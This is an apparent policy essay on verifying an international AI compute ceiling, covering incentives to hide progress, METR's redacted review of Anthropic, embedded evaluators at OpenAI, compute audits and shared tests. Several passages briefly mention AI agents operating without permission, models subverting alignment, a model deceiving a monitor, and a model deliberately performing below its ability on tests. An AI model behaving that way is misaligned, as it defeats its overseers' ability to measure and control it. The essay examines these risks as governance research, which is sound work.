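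The argument for concealment holds only if the leader is at the ceiling. When the ceiling falls to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the leader's largest run shrinks, but a trailing power with only enough chips for 10²⁴ FLOP loses nothing at first. The trailing power would have reason to report its discoveries and even to exaggerate them, although inspectors could ask for a demonstration.

The leader would also hide the method only if it expected to keep the secret, which is difficult when engineers change jobs, and if it cared more about its lead than about the danger. A government that thinks a threefold jump might produce a model nobody can control has its own reason to report the method. Its companies might disagree and hide the method from their own government too.

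With safety milestones, a leader with idle chips has reason to overstate its progress, because it can start a larger run as soon as the ceiling rises. A trailing rival with no spare chips gains from disputing the evidence. The rival may suspect the leader's reports of both slow algorithmic progress and fast safety progress, since either keeps the ceiling high. The leader may in turn suspect that the rival is questioning the safety evidence because it lacks chips.

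This conflict largely disappears if the ceiling is low. Both countries have enough chips for runs of 10²⁵ or even 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers in both would welcome a rise from 10²⁴. The greater risk would then be that both governments accept weak evidence for raising it. Rival inspectors would do little to prevent that, and reviewers with no stake in larger models would be more useful.

| What moves the ceiling | Reason to hide progress | Reason to exaggerate it |
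|---|---|---|
| A schedule fixed in advance | None from the rule | None |
| The most efficient party's methods | Strong for a party at the ceiling | A party short of chips can lower the leader's ceiling |
| Public methods | Strong, and developers need only stop publishing | Weak |
| Each party's own efficiency | Strong for a party at its ceiling | None, since only its own ceiling would fall |
| A limit on pretraining loss | None for methods, but developers gain if their models look worse | None |
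| Safety milestones | A party short of chips can play down safety results | Strong for a party with idle chips |

A fixed schedule is the easiest rule to trust because inspectors have to check only compute. But a ceiling set this way may fall much too slowly or too fast.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of what inspectors can learn comes from a friendly case, in which METR, an American non-profit, examined Anthropic, an American company, at Anthropic's invitation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, who held about fifteen interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment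 from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models.

METR had unusually deep access. Its list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. An agency building an efficiency index would want much the same material.

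In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. But the report opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

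METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The published evidence is less clear than the conclusion. On Anthropic's capability index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. A foreign government would have to trust METR that the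 unpublished evidence was stronger.

But removing the redactions would not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure what to make of it. The range from 1.3 to 3 comes from people who had seen that evidence. If efficiency used to triple every year and the whole acceleration came from algorithms, that range would put g between about 4 and 27.

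Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR assess whether AI agents inside them might start operating without permission. With a few exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The autumn assessment examined how fast research was advancing, which required data that a competitor could use. An efficiency index would measure almost the same thing, so companies would probably want to hide the same data.

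Wording can matter too. The risk report that Anthropic published in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The two versions don't contradict each other, but if a treaty had required a cut at a twofold speed-up, the decision could have depended on which version the inspectors read.

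METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold the company had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Terms for evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic began to give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company won't publish information that could help malicious actors or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Instead, it shows this information to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require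 narrow redactions, and it has less power to redact than it had for the November assessment. It also wants evaluators to check the figures it publishes about its research, including how it divides its compute.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

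Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let the team explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

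Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

OpenAI's pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it could produce evidence for safety milestones. It wouldn't show how much compute OpenAI's training methods save.

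### What a Chinese counterpart would require

Beijing would have little reason to accept METR's word, because METR is American and the company it assessed decided what it could publish. Chinese officials have not set out terms for inspections in their reported remarks since September, but they would probably want inspectors of their own choosing, the unredacted evidence, proof that the tested model was the one in use, and the freedom to report home without a company's approval. Washington would presumably want the same in China.

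Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep information from other developers, and it would have much more reason to keep such information from a Chinese government inspector. The inspector could leave every document behind and still remember the main ideas. A leading company would therefore be most reluctant to grant the access that would make its efficiency figures believable.

Safety evidence may be easier to share. A company can publish a monitoring technique without doing much to help a rival build a stronger model. Proof that the technique works on the company's newest model is more sensitive, since it would reveal something about the model.

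Inspectors from a neutral country would have less use for what they learned, but spies could target them. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, and had later tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An agency that held the secrets of both American and Chinese companies would attract far more capable attackers.

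### Medium-sized runs as a source of data

MIRI's draft agreement allows training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the authorities approve and monitor them. An agency could use these runs to measure algorithmic progress, because it would know how much compute each one took and could give every finished model the same tests. If this year's best run of 10²³ FLOP matched last year's best run of 3 × 10²³ on those tests, the methods in use would have become three times as efficient.

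Monitoring also makes secrecy less useful. A developer that uses a secret method in a monitored run gets a better model, and the tests show the improvement. To keep the method hidden, the developer has to leave it unused, make the model look weaker, or train outside the monitored sites. An unused method gives no advantage while the ceiling holds, though it adds to the overhang.

The runs would reveal little about methods that save compute only at a larger scale. In MIRI's version, they would also show little progress of any kind, because the approved list excludes new methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Inspectors who watch a run closely enough to confirm its compute may learn how the developer trains its models.

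The band would also shrink under an efficiency-indexed ceiling. At g = 3, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² FLOP after 4.2 years, leaving no monitored runs unless the lower line fell too.

### Disclosing how companies use their compute

A company could regularly report how much of its compute goes to research, safety work and customers, and let outside auditors check the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI needs such audited reports, even one based on waiting periods or safeguards, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors have to confirm that the company uses its reported compute for the stated purposes and has no unreported compute.

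Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks that includes an estimate of its own error. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company does not count as capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of the compute classed as other work were really used for capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only a hundredth were, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research.

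They think basic auditing would fail against a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all the compute at a company with a million H100s, that share could perform 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, almost twice the 10²⁶ that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. Such accuracy might be enough for a cap on research, but could not by itself show that nobody had broken a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP.

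Inspectors could close part of this gap without seeing any code by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The group could run models for customers but couldn't be used efficiently in a large training run.

Rivals could learn from compute disclosures that a company had moved many chips into research, but not what the research had found, and two companies with the same research budget may make very different progress. The incentive to report honestly is also weaker between countries. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where misreporting carries a penalty, such as in financial disclosures, but no court could impose such a penalty on a foreign government.

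### Shared tests and mixed teams

The two governments could each write half of the test questions and keep their half secret from the other. A sealed computer would run a model on both halves and release only the scores. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that run only code both parties have approved and keep each party's data hidden from the other, but they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model or its data centre.

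Splitting the questions would also help catch cheating. If Chinese models did much better on China's half than on America's, and American models showed no such difference, Chinese developers would probably have trained on their own government's questions. Joint tests would show how well a particular model did, but not whether a stronger model existed elsewhere, whether the tested model had performed below its ability, or how its developer had trained it.

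Mixed inspection teams would let both governments see the same evidence at the same time, so neither would depend on the other's summary. Team members could also interview staff, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. MIRI's draft instead supports separate verification by the United States and China, so neither has to trust a joint team, but each must admit the other's inspectors.

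A team could examine evidence on site and take away only its answer to an agreed question, such as whether efficiency had risen by more than a factor of three. It would also be useful, as METR's terms suggest, to give each inspector the right to state publicly whether the answer depended on material that the other government had not seen. Mixed teams would still see only what the host showed them or what they found themselves. They are better suited to counting chips than to judging safety cases, on which they could easily split along national lines.

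### Safety margins

The parties could also set the ceiling low enough that they don't need an exact measurement. Suppose they consider 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute safe, but fear that someone's secret methods are ten times as efficient as the ones inspectors know about. Lowering the ceiling to 10²⁵ FLOP would cover that possibility without anyone having to reveal their methods.

The margin shrinks if secret methods improve faster than known ones. If known methods improve by a factor of 1.2 a year and secret ones by a factor of 3, a tenfold margin lasts about two and a half years. It also limits honest developers to a tenth of the effective compute that the parties consider safe. And although the margin protects against danger, a leader with a secret method could still train a much better model than its rival without exceeding that safe level.

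Margins of error are less useful for safety milestones. An agency can allow for an efficiency estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten, but it has no similar figure for a monitor that may have stopped working because the model learned to deceive it. The parties can raise the ceiling in smaller steps, or require containment that would hold even if the monitor failed. If they still disagree about the evidence, the outcome depends on who has a veto.
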